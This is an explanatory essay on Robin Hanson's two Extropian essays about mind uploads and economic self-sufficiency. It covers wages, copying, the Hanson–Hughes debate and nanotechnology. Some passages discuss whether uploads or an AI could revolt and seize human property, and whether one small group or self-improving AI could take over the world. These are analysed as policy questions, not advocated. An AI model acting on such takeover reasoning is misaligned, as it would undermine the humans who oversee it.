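# Robin Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" and "Dreams of Autarky"

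## What are the two essays, and how did Hanson come to write them?

*If Uploads Come First* (1994) and *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) are two essays about future technology by the American economist Robin Hanson. In the first, Hanson works out what would happen to wages, population and politics if people learned to copy human minds into computers before they learned to build artificial intelligence. In the second, he argues that futurists greatly overestimate how self-sufficient machines, factories and small groups are likely to become. He therefore doubts that one small group could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson wrote both for the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists centred in California.

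### The Extropians

The Extropians took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. Their magazine, *Extropy*, came first. Its editors, Max More and T. O. Morrow, put out fifty copies of the first issue in August or September 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel 2000), a critical portrait of the movement. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994. The magazine stopped in 1996 after 17 issues, according to the index in Reboil's *Extropy*. Accounts differ on when the Extropy Institute was founded. *The Subculture* gives 1990, while Giulio Prisco's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* puts it in the 1980s. The magazine didn't announce the institute's launch until its ninth issue, two issues after Winter 1991.

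A reporter for The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City. They talked about living forever, freezing their brains at death, digital money, space colonies and thinking machines. Most also wanted little or no government, and Goertzel thought this mixture of technological optimism and libertarian politics made the movement unique.

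The social theory they liked best was spontaneous order, the idea that a complex and useful arrangement can grow out of many people following simple rules, with nobody designing the whole. *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a history of the movement, lists it among the official Extropian principles. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) gave markets, languages and biological evolution as examples. He argued against central planning on the grounds that planners can't get the knowledge they need. A producer can't put into words much of what she knows, so no planner could collect it, and by the time official statistics come out the economy has changed. In a market nobody has to know everything, because prices pass along the part that each person needs.

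Members of the list seem to have made a game of this as well as advocating it. In the *Extropians Digest* (1993) for 17 July, seven of the 23 messages concern new regulations for HEx, evidently an exchange, and another has the subject line "sell mwm 100 20". The same digest warns subscribers that the list is private and forbids them to forward messages. Hal Finney, a cryptographer and a regular on the list, later regretted this. Prisco quotes him as writing in 2006 that much of the early discussion had been lost because of the policy of "quasi-secrecy". The archive that Prisco points to begins in 1996, so readers can still follow much of the argument over *Dreams of Autarky* message by message, but most of the discussion that went into *If Uploads Come First* is probably lost.

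Hanson came to economics from computing. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he says that nine years of AI research gave him the impression that AI is very hard. At the end of 1990 he signed his messages from NASA's Ames Research Center in California. He signed a later message to the Extropians' list, *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, from Caltech. When he posted the first version of *Dreams of Autarky* to the list on 9 September 1999, he signed it as an assistant professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia. Between 1990 and 1999 he also became one of the magazine's regular writers. Issue 8 carried his proposal for "idea futures", betting markets on scientific questions, and he appeared again in issues 12, 13 and 14. The Observer named him "chief among the thinkers".

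Hanson had a reason to publish such work in a fan magazine. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he complains that academics hardly discuss the far future because it is hard to be rigorous about it and they don't want to be taken for the "sloppy wishful thinkers" who dominate the subject. He lists the uploads essay among his non-academic publications, but it cites the *American Economic Review* and includes a footnote on utility functions, as if he wanted economists to check it.

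### Uploads, AI and nanotechnology

An upload, in Hanson's sense, is a working computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, researchers would first need good models of the brain's small parts (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) that predict how each part changes in response to its neighbours. They would then take a real brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and simulate them all on a computer. If the models are good enough, the simulation should respond to sights and sounds much as the original person would have.

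Making an upload does not require understanding how the brain's parts add up to thought. Hanson compares the job to porting a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing why the program works. He does not try to settle whether an upload would feel anything, but writes that many people would believe it did because it would act that way. He does dismiss one scientific objection, based on the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that quantum gravity plays an important part in the brain. If Penrose were right, a model built from simple local parts might fail. Hanson reviewed Penrose's book in 1991 and called the theory very unlikely, as he records in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*.

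In these essays, human-level artificial intelligence means software that matches the human mind and that programmers designed from scratch. The 1994 essay depends on the guess that designing such software is harder than copying an existing mind. In the 1999 essay, Hanson measures success by the Turing test, which a computer passes if a person conversing with it from a distance takes it for a human.

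Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing with control over where each atom goes. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation*, which described microscopic, bacteria-like factories that could copy themselves and turn all sorts of material into useful things. Enthusiasts called the basic machine an assembler. Drexler later came to favour general-purpose factories about the size of a refrigerator. Many Extropians expected one version or the other to make almost everything cheap.

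### From "Nanoland" to the uploads essay

Hanson had the core of the 1994 argument more than three years earlier. On 31 December 1990 he posted *Down and Out in Nanoland* (Hanson 1990) to sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group on nanotechnology. The post opened with the claim that with nanotechnology "most people may be living near the edge of poverty". Hanson called the claim outrageous and said he offered it to stimulate discussion.

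Hanson divided the future into three ages. In the age of replication, assemblers make wealth grow much faster than population, and nearly everyone does well. In the age of uploading, assemblers take brains apart and rebuild the people in better hardware. Minds are then easy to copy, some people will choose to copy themselves, and the number of minds can grow faster than wealth until most copies are poor. In the age of AI, designed programs compete with human minds, or people learn to merge and modify minds. Hanson found it very hard to predict what would come after that.

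Hanson called a copy "poor" if most of its capital was tied up in its own body. Such a copy must manage the rest carefully, because a bankrupt copy gets erased. It accepts harsh and alien work to survive, and many such copies die anyway. A copy in trouble might sell its fast brain and move into a slower one, but a mind used to one speed may compete badly at another and keep getting poorer. People who entered this age rich and refused to copy themselves could "live like kings", but they would own a shrinking share of the economy, because Hanson thought copies were the best investment. For example, he argued that one mind directing a billion dumb digging machines would mine an asteroid less well than a thousand or a million minds with half as many machines. Hanson counted himself among those who might choose many poor copies to have some influence on the long run. He ended by asking where the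 argument went wrong.

"If Uploads Come First", dated 8 March 1994, appeared in issue 13 of *Extropy*. The magazine had already covered uploading in David Justin Ross's "Persons, Programs, and Uploading Consciousness" (issue 9) and Ralph Merkle's "Uploading Consciousness" (issue 11). Hanson thanks More, Finney, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, among others, for comments on drafts, and says that many of the earlier discussions took place on the Extropians' list.

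The essay differs from the 1990 post in two ways. First, it no longer depends on nanotechnology. In the post, assemblers do the scanning and so must come first, whereas the essay requires only that uploads come before human-level AI, by whatever means. Hanson even names nanotechnology in his opening paragraph as a subject on which it is hard to say anything with confidence. Second, the essay describes a labour market, with loans, falling wages and selection for copies who will work for little, while the post had simply supposed that some people would choose to copy themselves.

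### The "Nanarchy" exchange

In the issue before the one with the uploads essay, *Extropy* printed an e-mail debate between Hanson, Drexler, Finney, Nick Szabo and a contributor named Dinkelacker under the title "Nanarchy". Mark S. Miller coined the word, which the *Nanotechnology Glossary N* (2008) defines as automatic law enforcement by tiny machines or robots with no human control. By Hanson's summary, he doubted that the transition to nanotechnology would be as sudden as Drexler feared, and he worried about the attempt to solve politics "by creating nano-robots to rule us all".

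The two points are connected, because handing law and defence to machines in advance looks most attractive to somebody who expects change too quick for ordinary politics to handle. The debate was still going in August 2001, when a list message, *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, objected to the idea that a single ruling AI is the only realistic alternative to global death. Its writer thought that the nanarchy article had already covered much of this.

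Hanson doubts that nanotechnology will arrive suddenly, but an essay from the same year promises a "sharp transition". He explains the contrast in a footnote. If nanotechnology comes late, ordinary manufacturing will have improved by then, so the step up will be smaller. Late uploads would bring a bigger step, because computers will have become cheaper and copies will be cheap and fast from the first day. He adds that engineers could make the nanotechnology transition more sudden too by designing devices ahead of time. He does not spell out a further difference. A factory that is nearly as good as an assembler is still worth a lot, but a brain model that is nearly good enough probably goes mad, on Hanson's account, so uploading would be worth little until it worked and a great deal immediately afterwards.

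### How "Dreams of Autarky" took shape

The theme of the second essay also appeared early, in arguments about nanotechnology on the Extropians' list. In September 1996 Dan Clemmensen wrote that nanotechnology would make it cheaper to produce almost anything locally than to ship it, so anyone who liked could drop out of the global economy. Hanson (1996), in a reply of 22 September, told him to defend this. He pointed out that efficient physical production is not what drives the present economy, and that firms also pay to invent products, retool for them and sell them. In *One NanoDream, Deconstructed* he went through the conditions needed for a self-sufficient life on one's own plot of land. These included free designs as good as private ones, property rights that were cheap to enforce, and people who preferred isolation to cities. He could imagine plausible arguments on each point, but asked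 how likely it was that all the conditions would be met.

By 1999 he had decided that this was a general habit of mind. In his post of 9 September, he proposed that four dreams of the future all assume an unusual degree of autarky, or self-sufficiency: all-purpose nanotechnological factories, near-term space colonies, AI that passes the Turing test, and a "local singularity" in which one small group suddenly grows big enough to take over everything. He ended with two shorter cases, academics who long to be polymaths and people who want to choose their own law.

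List members replied at once, and some of their replies changed the text. David Blenkinsop objected that organisms are hardly autonomous, since they live in ecologies. Hanson (1999) replied on 17 September that he had meant relatively autonomous, and the later version changes the post's "largely autonomous creatures" to "relatively-autonomous" ones. Another reader thought that any group capable of a sudden takeover would have to be at least a small country or a major corporation. Hanson answered "Fair enough" the same day and said he had already worked this in, and the later version repeats the reader's guess almost exactly.

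The web version is dated September 2001. It is much longer and adds a case on cryptographic credentials, which would let people keep their dealings with employers, shops and friends separate. A new introduction presents the essay as a search for bias on "our" side, meaning among people who expect very large changes. Hanson had picked examples from topics that interested his own side. *Extropy* had run articles on privately produced law, electronic cash, ocean colonies and the settlement of space. His main objection was that the world is rich because everyone depends on everyone else's specialised work, which admirers of markets should have found hard to dismiss.

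Hanson later posted selections from "Dreams of Autarky" on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, calling it "my 1999 essay". It is also chapter 26 of a 2013 book of debate by Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues. Yudkowsky was a young Extropian when Hanson wrote the essay. Goertzel describes Yudkowsky's plan at the time as "seed AI", a modest program that could rewrite its own code to make itself smarter and smarter. This is close to one of the local singularities Hanson had in mind.

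### Speed and locality

Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between speed and locality. Speed is how quickly the economy changes, and locality is whether the change happens in one laboratory, company or country while everyone else stands still. If the whole world economy doubled every month, with all its parts trading and growing together, life would change beyond recognition, but no group would necessarily gain on any other. If instead a single firm producing a millionth of world output doubled its output every month while the rest of the world grew as it does now, the firm would match everyone else's combined output in about twenty months.

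Hanson thought economic growth might speed up dramatically. In a 1998 article, "Is a singularity just around the corner?", he estimated from historical trends that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half. A new technology could bring the switch forward, but only if it greatly raised the return on the worst investment that people anywhere still expected to make. To do that, it would have to improve almost every kind of capital, so the resulting growth would be broad. The 2001 text of *Dreams of Autarky*, unlike the original post, also concedes that growth might accelerate. World output had lately doubled about every fifteen years, compared with every thousand years before the industrial revolution and every two hundred thousand before farming, so Hanson thought it "not crazy" to expect a further acceleration. He doubted that a small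 group could have the acceleration to itself.

The 1994 essay is almost entirely about speed. Hanson expects a sharp transition, but one that happens through lenders, factories and labour markets, and ordinary people can share in the gains by owning stock. He says little about a lone superagent, meaning a single mind or group strong enough to overrule everyone else. He comes closest when he asks whether uploads as a class might seize power, and he answers by asking why short people do not get together one night and kill all the tall ones.

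## What would happen if human minds could be copied before AI was built?

Hanson's 1994 argument begins in a world much richer than ours, where people still have to work. Computers have as much raw power as the brain, but nobody can write software that matches the mind. Machines beat people at many tasks and make workers far more productive. But employers who cut human labour lose substantial output, so most wealth still consists of people's ability to earn wages. In a footnote, Hanson uses a standard model of work and leisure to explain why richer people would keep working. Higher pay makes time off easier to afford but also raises the earnings lost with each free hour, and in this model the two effects roughly cancel. This would change for someone who owned a hundred loyal human-level AIs, because her income would hardly depend on her own work.

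Researchers then copy the first human brain onto a computer. They have a worker with a trained adult's skills, even though they don't understand how it thinks. A second copy costs only the hardware to run it.

### How copying lowers wages

Hanson thinks that natural selection should eventually favour people who want large families. So far economic growth has kept ahead of births, and in September 1996 he told the Extropians' list that growth might soon exceed any rate at which people can have babies. "But with uploads, this limit should go away," he added. Dan Clemmensen couldn't see why, because he thought of an upload as one person continuing in digital form. Hanson replied that uploads are digital and so presumably easy to copy. Nobody has to raise or train a copy, so the number of uploads can grow as fast as factories can build brains, as long as somebody will pay for them.

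Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She has no strong feelings about having more people like herself around, and somebody offers to pay for a copy. The copy won't get her possessions, job or spouse. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt and pay back the price of its brain and body. The same reasoning holds for each further copy until wages have fallen to the minimum.

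In July 2000 Hanson compared hiring a human for $50,000 a year with hiring an upload for $500. The other figures in this example are only illustrations. Suppose each copy of an uploaded contract lawyer needs $350 a year for hardware and power and $100 for loan repayments, and the lawyer thinks another $50 would make a copy's life worth living. The lowest wage she will accept is then $500. While contract lawyers earn $50,000, lending money to make a copy carries little risk, so she keeps copying herself and the wage keeps falling. Another uploaded lawyer, who insists on $5,000, stops making copies when the wage falls to that level, but the first one continues. If clients spend $50 million a year on contracts throughout, they employ 1,000 humans at the start and 100,000 uploads at the end, nearly all of them copies of the first lawyer.

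The process needs only enough willing uploads that they can't agree to keep wages up. In a later interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson said the wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete. If training costs $1 million and is shared by a million copies, it adds one dollar to the cost of each.

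Hanson expects these changes to take time, partly because people learn most jobs from their colleagues. The first uploads would also lack good bodies, so he thinks janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A large group of copies of one person would lack variety of thought, which matters in creative trades. Their similarity might help in contract law, because clients who trusted one copy would have reason to trust the others.

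### Which minds would spread

Few people who would make productive uploads would now agree to work for a subsistence wage. Hanson thinks this would soon stop mattering, because the handful who accept would make many more copies than those who refuse, and the copies would inherit their values almost exactly. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who are content with little, since they are the most likely to repay. On the list, Hanson concluded that "the meek may well inherit the earth." He reasoned that a firm spending a billion dollars on one upload, in order to sell billions of copies, would want somebody smart and tough, but also modest, uncomplaining and willing to be switched off.

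Because new copies cost money, Hanson expects selection to favor values that earn a copy family the highest long-run return, so uploads would not end up as poor as possible. Rest counts as an investment if it makes a worker more productive. Families that copy themselves just for pleasure grow quickly and then fall behind, while those reluctant to copy fall behind from the start.

Attitudes to death would change too. Most people would refuse a venture that will probably fail and leave the copy who tries it bankrupt and erased. But a family whose members think of this as no worse than forgetting a drunken party can send many copies and live off the few that succeed. The family would still have reason to avoid gambles that stake all its members at once. Hanson suggests in a footnote that evolved values would be roughly logarithmic in the returns from short, independent periods. Over many periods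 a family's wealth is the product of its returns, so the family that does best maximises the average logarithm of its return. A coin toss that either triples a family's wealth or wipes it out has an average profit of 50 percent, but a family that accepts it every year soon has nothing.

All of this assumes that people can copy a mind only as a whole. Anders Sandberg, a regular on the list, pointed this out in October 1997. He wrote that his sense of humour came from his entire neural network, so nobody could easily copy it alone. He thought this would change as people learned to reverse-engineer minds. Hanson ends the upload era at about the same point, as he had in 1990.

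### Wages and total wealth in the 1998 model

One list member complained that Hanson had looked only at the supply of labour, and argued that uploads would also spend money, which should help to hold wages up. Hanson answered that his growth model included this effect and gave the same result.

Hanson's 1998 model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives output as Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour includes both human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines cost too much to build, wages are proportional to output per person. Once they are profitable, investors put money into intelligent machines and ordinary computers until both earn the same return. The wage then equals (I − g)P, where P is the price of computers, I is the interest rate and g is the growth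 rate of P, which is negative while prices fall. With a steady interest rate, wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

Hanson cautiously assumed that computer prices halve every two years, the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology improves by 1 percent a year. Under these assumptions, output doubles every 16 years without intelligent machines, but with them it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. Wages then halve every two years, so a wage of $50,000 would fall to $500 in a little over thirteen years.

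The 1994 essay did not explain why two centuries of machinery had raised wages. The fuller versions of the model include many kinds of job, and a machine that does one job well makes the people in the other jobs more valuable. Wages can rise for a long time, then, and fall only when machines do most jobs. That shift could be fast. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years. Wages could also keep rising if people with money insisted on human service for its own sake.

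Ordinary people's incomes can grow while their wages collapse, but only if they keep their share of the capital. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2011) after a conversation with Hanson, summed up this outcome as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", meaning that humans would have plenty while machines lived at subsistence. A reader called Khoth replied that wages would fall to what a robot needs, which is probably less than a human needs, and that most humans don't own much land or capital.

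### Could everyone gain?

Hanson therefore advised people in 1994 to spread their wealth over mutual funds and real estate, look for ways to sell fractions of their future wages, and otherwise save more. If voters demanded protection, he said politicians should tax uploads rather than ban them, and give the money to those who lose out. A ban would throw away the new wealth, and some other country would develop uploads anyway. He thought delay would make things worse, because late uploads would arrive more suddenly and the first few families would have a bigger lead over everyone else.

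He also thought the uploads would have no complaint, because by choosing to copy themselves they would show that they preferred many poorer copies to one rich one, as parents prefer children to money. On 15 July 2000 Hal Finney objected that this doesn't follow. Each upload might prefer a world with a thousand copies earning $1 million each to one with a million copies earning $1,000 each. But each decides only whether to make one or two more copies, and may be right to make them, even though together the uploads drive wages down to a level that none of them wanted.

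Hanson replied that this was a pecuniary externality, a harm that reaches others only through changed prices or wages. When a new copy pushes wages down, employers gain what workers lose, whereas nobody gains from the harm pollution does to neighbours. In a competitive market, the lower wages cause no net harm, and the new copy's work is an added benefit.

Finney's numbers illustrate Hanson's point. Total pay is $1 billion a year in both of his cases. Suppose employers would spend that amount on upload labour at any wage. If the value of each extra worker is the most an employer would pay for her, the additional 999,000 copies add about $6.9 billion a year to output. Employers keep all of this because total pay doesn't change. The first thousand uploads together lose $999 million a year, so employers could compensate them in full and still be nearly $6 billion a year better off.

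Hanson claimed that "there exists a redistribution" that leaves every creature better off, and two days later he set out the reasoning in five steps. He showed that everyone could gain, but not that everyone would. In the fourth step, he granted that people typically don't arrange such transfers, though taxes and court settlements sometimes achieve them. In the fifth, he said that people can protect themselves without any transfer by diversifying what they own. That works for someone who has assets and acts early. A copy who starts with nothing but a loan has no assets to diversify, and a worker who waits until uploads are close will find that buyers expect wages to fall and offer little for a share of hers. Hanson also didn't answer Finney's point that the copies' choices don't prove they like the result.

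### The debate with James Hughes

The bioethicist James Hughes called the essay a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Hanson found the passage in March 2006 and replied on a transhumanist mailing list, which reopened the question of who would pay whom. A journal published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007).

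Hanson protested that he had made a forecast, and that economists usually start from a case with little regulation because it is the simplest. He denied Hughes's claims that he had predicted a ruling elite and dismissed redistribution. Hughes thought Hanson was plainly excited by this future and accepted taxes only as a concession to angry voters. The essay partly supports both men. It has no ruling elite, and it does recommend a tax. But Hanson also wrote that the scenario excited him, and he advocated for it by urging readers to speed up the technology and prepare the public for it.

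Hanson asked several times whom Hughes wanted to tax, and for whose benefit. A family of a million copies might be very rich in total but very poor per copy. A human might have a much higher income than any upload but need far more to stay alive. As Hanson had noted in 1994, a tax on uploads to help humans would take from those who were poor per head and give to the relatively rich. Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you." He later agreed that deciding whether to treat a family of copies as one rich person or many poor ones was a serious problem, and he suggested a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

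Hughes and Hanson also disagreed about uploads who don't exist yet. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so governments could limit copying to keep wages up. Hanson leaned towards counting everyone who might exist, and he thought it good to create lives worth living. On that view, a policy that raises wages by preventing most uploads from existing gives up a great deal of good.

Hanson doubted such a policy would work anyway. Suppose an upload's hardware costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay them $1 million a year, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000. To stop him, the authorities might have to inspect every computer in the world that could run an upload. Hughes accepted that this would require global governance. He wanted stronger states and hoped technology would make enforcement cheaper.

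In his closing statement, Hanson said that everything depended on the details and that he wouldn't endorse slogans about equality. He thought the political right should also find the scenario troubling, since it might contain far more men than women and almost no children. Hughes accepted Hanson's assurance that his purpose had been academic but remained sceptical, because the essay had set aside so much that voters and governments might do. He asked Hanson to describe a future that people could want. Hughes offered as a model an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which proposed restraining this kind of competition through a "singleton", a single top-level decision-maker for the world, though Hughes doubted that most people would want to live under one.

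### Would uploads revolt?

Hanson compared uploads to short people, who leave the tall alone because they know another group might be next and because they have tall friends. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that slaves and segregated classes have rebelled. He therefore advised letting uploads live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people, and not treating them as property.

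The comparison is weak in several places. Copies of one person share her memories and values, which gives them a reason to trust one another that short people lack. Hanson expected some copy families to be very loyal, and Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, later based an objection on such loyalty. Short people also need tall people's work, but uploads would soon do nearly all the work themselves, and humans would contribute mainly their claims to loans, land and shares. Uploads could also plan quickly, since Hanson imagines some that run 260 times faster than humans, for whom a ten-hour night would last more than three months.

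Hanson is more convincing when he argues that uploads would hesitate to seize human property because theirs might be next. Uploads would own things and lend to each other under the same laws that protect human owners, so an upload with savings would have reason to fear a general seizure of property. But many uploads would have no savings if competition kept their pay at subsistence, and the argument wouldn't apply to them.

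A footnote extends the argument to any AI "capable of wanting to revolt". This works only if the AI owns property, fears losing it and has ties to people outside its own group. A human upload might bring some of that from its earlier life. An AI owned by a firm has no property to lose, and is in the position Hanson warned against for uploads.

### Cost, timing and what came first

Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, doubted in July 2000 that uploads would become cheap in time to matter. Early hardware would fill a room, and he guessed that the cost of running an upload would take 10 to 15 years to fall below a person's food budget. Meanwhile, nanotechnology would lower the cost of living and therefore of human labour, and links between brains and computers would make people more productive. He also asked what good 15,000 copies of one accountant would do, and wrote that a firm with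 3,000 scriptwriters would need 3,000 directors.

Hanson replied that wages had risen for centuries while computer costs had fallen for decades, and that most aids for human workers would help uploads too. A copy would not have to learn faster than a human to earn a human's pay. As for the missing directors, he had already argued in 1994 that lenders would pay for copies to learn any trade where wages were high enough. In *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) reduced his claim to the premise that running an upload would become cheaper than hiring a human while human labour was still valuable, and well before most people could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. Firms would then make the first uploads, and copies of a few dozen people might fill most jobs before anyone else was uploaded. The premise covers only costs, and another message in the thread predicted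 that voters would restrict uploads to save their own jobs, whatever the costs were.

Bradbury also objected that AI software might take the work first. Hanson conceded that this was possible, and it has happened. By December 2026 firms were selling AI systems that do a good deal of skilled work, while nobody had uploaded even a mouse. Engineers built these systems by training large networks on human writing and on practice tasks, and they still understand the results poorly. They did not have to work out how intelligence functions and then write it down, which Hanson had thought would be so hard. He had noticed that people can copy a skill without understanding it, but he expected them to copy it from brain tissue.

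Brain emulation is far behind AI. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no method has yet recorded the individual signals of nearly all the neurons in any animal at once. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons, that walks and grooms itself in a simulated world. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that it cannot form memories, and a human upload with the same defect could not learn a job. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that mapping all their connections would cost about $100 billion, even with costs falling towards a dollar per neuron by 2030. In 2000 Hanson thought it likely that a first upload would cost less than $1 billion. The same summary names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, whereas Bradbury worried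 mostly about computers. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, expects a human emulation in perhaps a few decades.

Much of the economics also applies to AI that isn't copied from a brain. A firm that owns a capable AI can copy it as cheaply as Hanson's lawyer copies herself, and it needs no agreement about what makes a life worth living. If rival firms do the same, the price of the work should fall towards the cost of hardware plus a share of the cost of training. Hanson's 1998 model covers this case, and the machines in it may be free agents who repay their debts or may be owned by investors. In both cases output grows and human wages can fall, so people's incomes come to depend on what they own. In 1994 he wrote in a footnote that people should diversify in the same way if AI came first.

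Hanson's claims about the uploads' own choices apply only to minds that own themselves. Developers and customers decide which AI systems get copied, so a firm's AI does not show by copying itself that it prefers many poor copies to one rich one. It also does not keep its earnings to spend on descendants, so there is no reason to expect selection for thrift, patience or a logarithmic taste for risk. Hanson's description of the meek worker a firm would pick fits this case better than his account of self-financing families.

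## Why did Hanson doubt that a small group could outgrow the rest of the world?

Hanson begins "Dreams of Autarky" by pointing out that a cell makes most of what it needs, and that a human body needs little beyond air, water, food and some warmth. Until a few centuries ago, most people also lived in small tribes that could manage largely without outsiders. Then towns specialised, followed by regions and whole countries. Shops now sell goods from far away, made with parts from other distant places. All this shipping costs much less than people gain from specialising, partly because specialists who work near each other improve faster.

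Hanson concludes from this history that isolation makes groups poorer and will continue to do so. New technology makes small isolated groups more capable, but it does the same for small groups that trade, and those remain far ahead. He also argues that human minds evolved in self-sufficient tribes and haven't caught up with the change. As evidence, he mentions how willing people are to restrict foreign trade without realising how much of their wealth depends on it. He suggests that futurists make a similar mistake, perhaps unconsciously, when they imagine the political and economic units of the future.

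Even if the psychological claim explains why somebody holds a belief, it doesn't show that the belief is false. It also doesn't easily explain the disagreement on the list, since Hanson's ancestors lived in the same kind of tribes as everyone else's. David Blenkinsop, who replied the day after Hanson's first post, suggested that the world is complicated and people find it simpler to ignore most of its connections while working on a local problem. In July 2000, Chris Hibbert blamed unfamiliarity with economics, which would at least explain why Hanson, an economist, saw things differently.

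Hanson's argument therefore depends on the economic claim. He grants that extreme self-sufficiency is physically possible, and asks whether people will think it worth the cost. That is a good test for a colony, which fails if nobody wants to pay for it. It works less well for a takeover, because the losers have no choice and a group that expects to win the world may accept a very high cost.

### Space colonies, private identities and private law

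Hanson expects growth to push people off the planet within thousands or tens of thousands of years, but he objects to the forecast, already half a century old when he wrote, that massive space colonies are only a decade or two away. He thinks space differs from the Americas, to which enthusiasts compared it. European farming communities were already largely self-sufficient, and their methods worked in the new country. Even so, they didn't cross the ocean in large numbers until the trip cost about as much as moving within Europe. A space colony could import only a tiny fraction of its materials, and few of Earth's technologies would work there unchanged. A self-sufficient town would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica, and hardly anyone wants to build one there. When Hibbert asked what else might increase trade with space, Hanson couldn't suggest much, because space offers volume,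 matter and energy, which Earth already has in plenty.

Hanson also questions two legal and social forms of independence, cryptographic credentials and private law. With the credentials, a job applicant could prove that she went to a good school without revealing who she was. Hanson expects employers to ask for more. People also like to meet in person and talk about each other, and one small leak can reveal that two identities belong to the same person. Under private law, each person would subscribe to a legal service, and the services would negotiate treaties to govern disputes between their customers, including disputes over accidents and crimes. But a driver has to decide how careful to be before she knows which service a pedestrian uses. Some advocates imagined that people would wear pins to show which service they used. Hanson adds that if other people's treaties affect how two customers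 deal with each other, those two will want a say in the treaties, and the law will no longer be private.

Hanson may be right about both, but the division of labour is barely relevant. These schemes face problems because information leaks out and because accidents involve strangers, so evidence that home production is expensive would not count against them.

### Nanotechnology and the list of assumptions

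Hanson worked out the nanotechnology case first and in the most detail. In a list message of 23 September 1996, he told Dan Clemmensen that he thought production, including the labour to run it, took only about 15 percent of US output. His 2001 essay puts all manufacturing at about 15 percent of GDP and its physical capital at about 5 percent. He argues that control over atoms directly promises to make only that capital cheap. If factories and machines were free, people would therefore save about 5 percent of what the economy produces, or about 15 percent if manufacturing itself were free.

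These shares are good evidence against the idea that cheap factories alone would make an economy unnecessary. They are a weaker guide to the total value of nanotechnology, because they count only what people spend on existing kinds of goods. In a later paper, *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson expects that atomic precision may also allow many new products, such as smaller sensors and perhaps tiny medical implants.

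Besides placing atoms, genie nanotech would have to work out how to manufacture any design it was given, then build a plant to do so, with quality control, waste management and error recovery. Hanson concludes that this requires AI far beyond anything available in 2001. The word "genie" probably came from Lyle Burkhead, whom Hanson thanks for comments. In *SCI and ECON Nanotech*, Burkhead (1996) had described a world in which everyone owned a "genie machine" that contained a whole economy. He thought people should first ask why there is trade now. By April 1999 he was defining the "genie" hypothesis as the idea that AI systems at least as intelligent as humans will work for us for free.

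On the same day as Burkhead's 1996 message, Hanson posted "One NanoDream, Deconstructed", in which he tried to list everything that Clemmensen, Rich Artym and John Clark seemed to assume. The device they imagined would break down ordinary material into feedstock and scan objects up to the size of a house. It would then plan how to build a copy, retool itself, do the work with few errors and maintain itself. It would be smaller than a house and could replace itself within a year using what an acre of land provides.

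Other conditions concerned law and society. Governments would have to protect land strictly and cheaply but let people copy designs largely unpunished. Enough land would have to be available, which a population explosion among uploads could prevent, and ordinary people would have to be able to afford an acre. Hanson had little doubt that somebody could eventually build the device, but he asked how likely it was that all the other conditions would hold too. If there were seven conditions, each with an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all seven holding would be only about one in five.

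Clemmensen agreed that the assumptions must all hold. He dropped the ones about scanning and planning, since he would be content with free designs made from scratch, and he thought the scenario unlikely because superintelligence would come first. But he added that a gradual change from the present economy to a nanotechnological one also rests on many assumptions, which he thought at least as doubtful, though he didn't list them. This is a fair warning about the method, because almost any detailed forecast looks improbable once it is divided into enough parts. In 1996 Hanson could answer that he wasn't forecasting. He had told Clemmensen that he didn't want to assume either case and only wanted people to admit the uncertainties at the start. By 1999 he was predicting slow change himself, so the warning applied to him too.

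Artym rejected the whole list as "old world" thinking. He wrote that nobody could enforce copyright and that an acre would mean nothing to people who could tunnel through the Earth's crust. He called the chances of the scenario colossal because nobody had found a way to stop it. Hanson answered that he couldn't take Artym's word for such claims, and that people who believe in a scenario should write out its assumptions themselves. Artym did offer evidence against Hanson's suggestion that free designs might be much worse than private ones. He replied that thousands of volunteers already supported the free GNU software for programmers better than any company supported its own.

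Clemmensen also made a more modest claim, that anyone who wished could leave the economy. Hanson replied that people can already do that. A week earlier, he had pointed out that he and Clemmensen could go and live as mountain men, which wasn't a bad life by historical standards, now that even mountain men can afford guns and flashlights. That life is poor only compared with staying in the economy. Clemmensen objected that a mountain man works hard for his living, while the owner of a nanofactory would hardly work at all. Hanson thought such an easy life would require intelligent machines, and so would come late, when much else might have changed.

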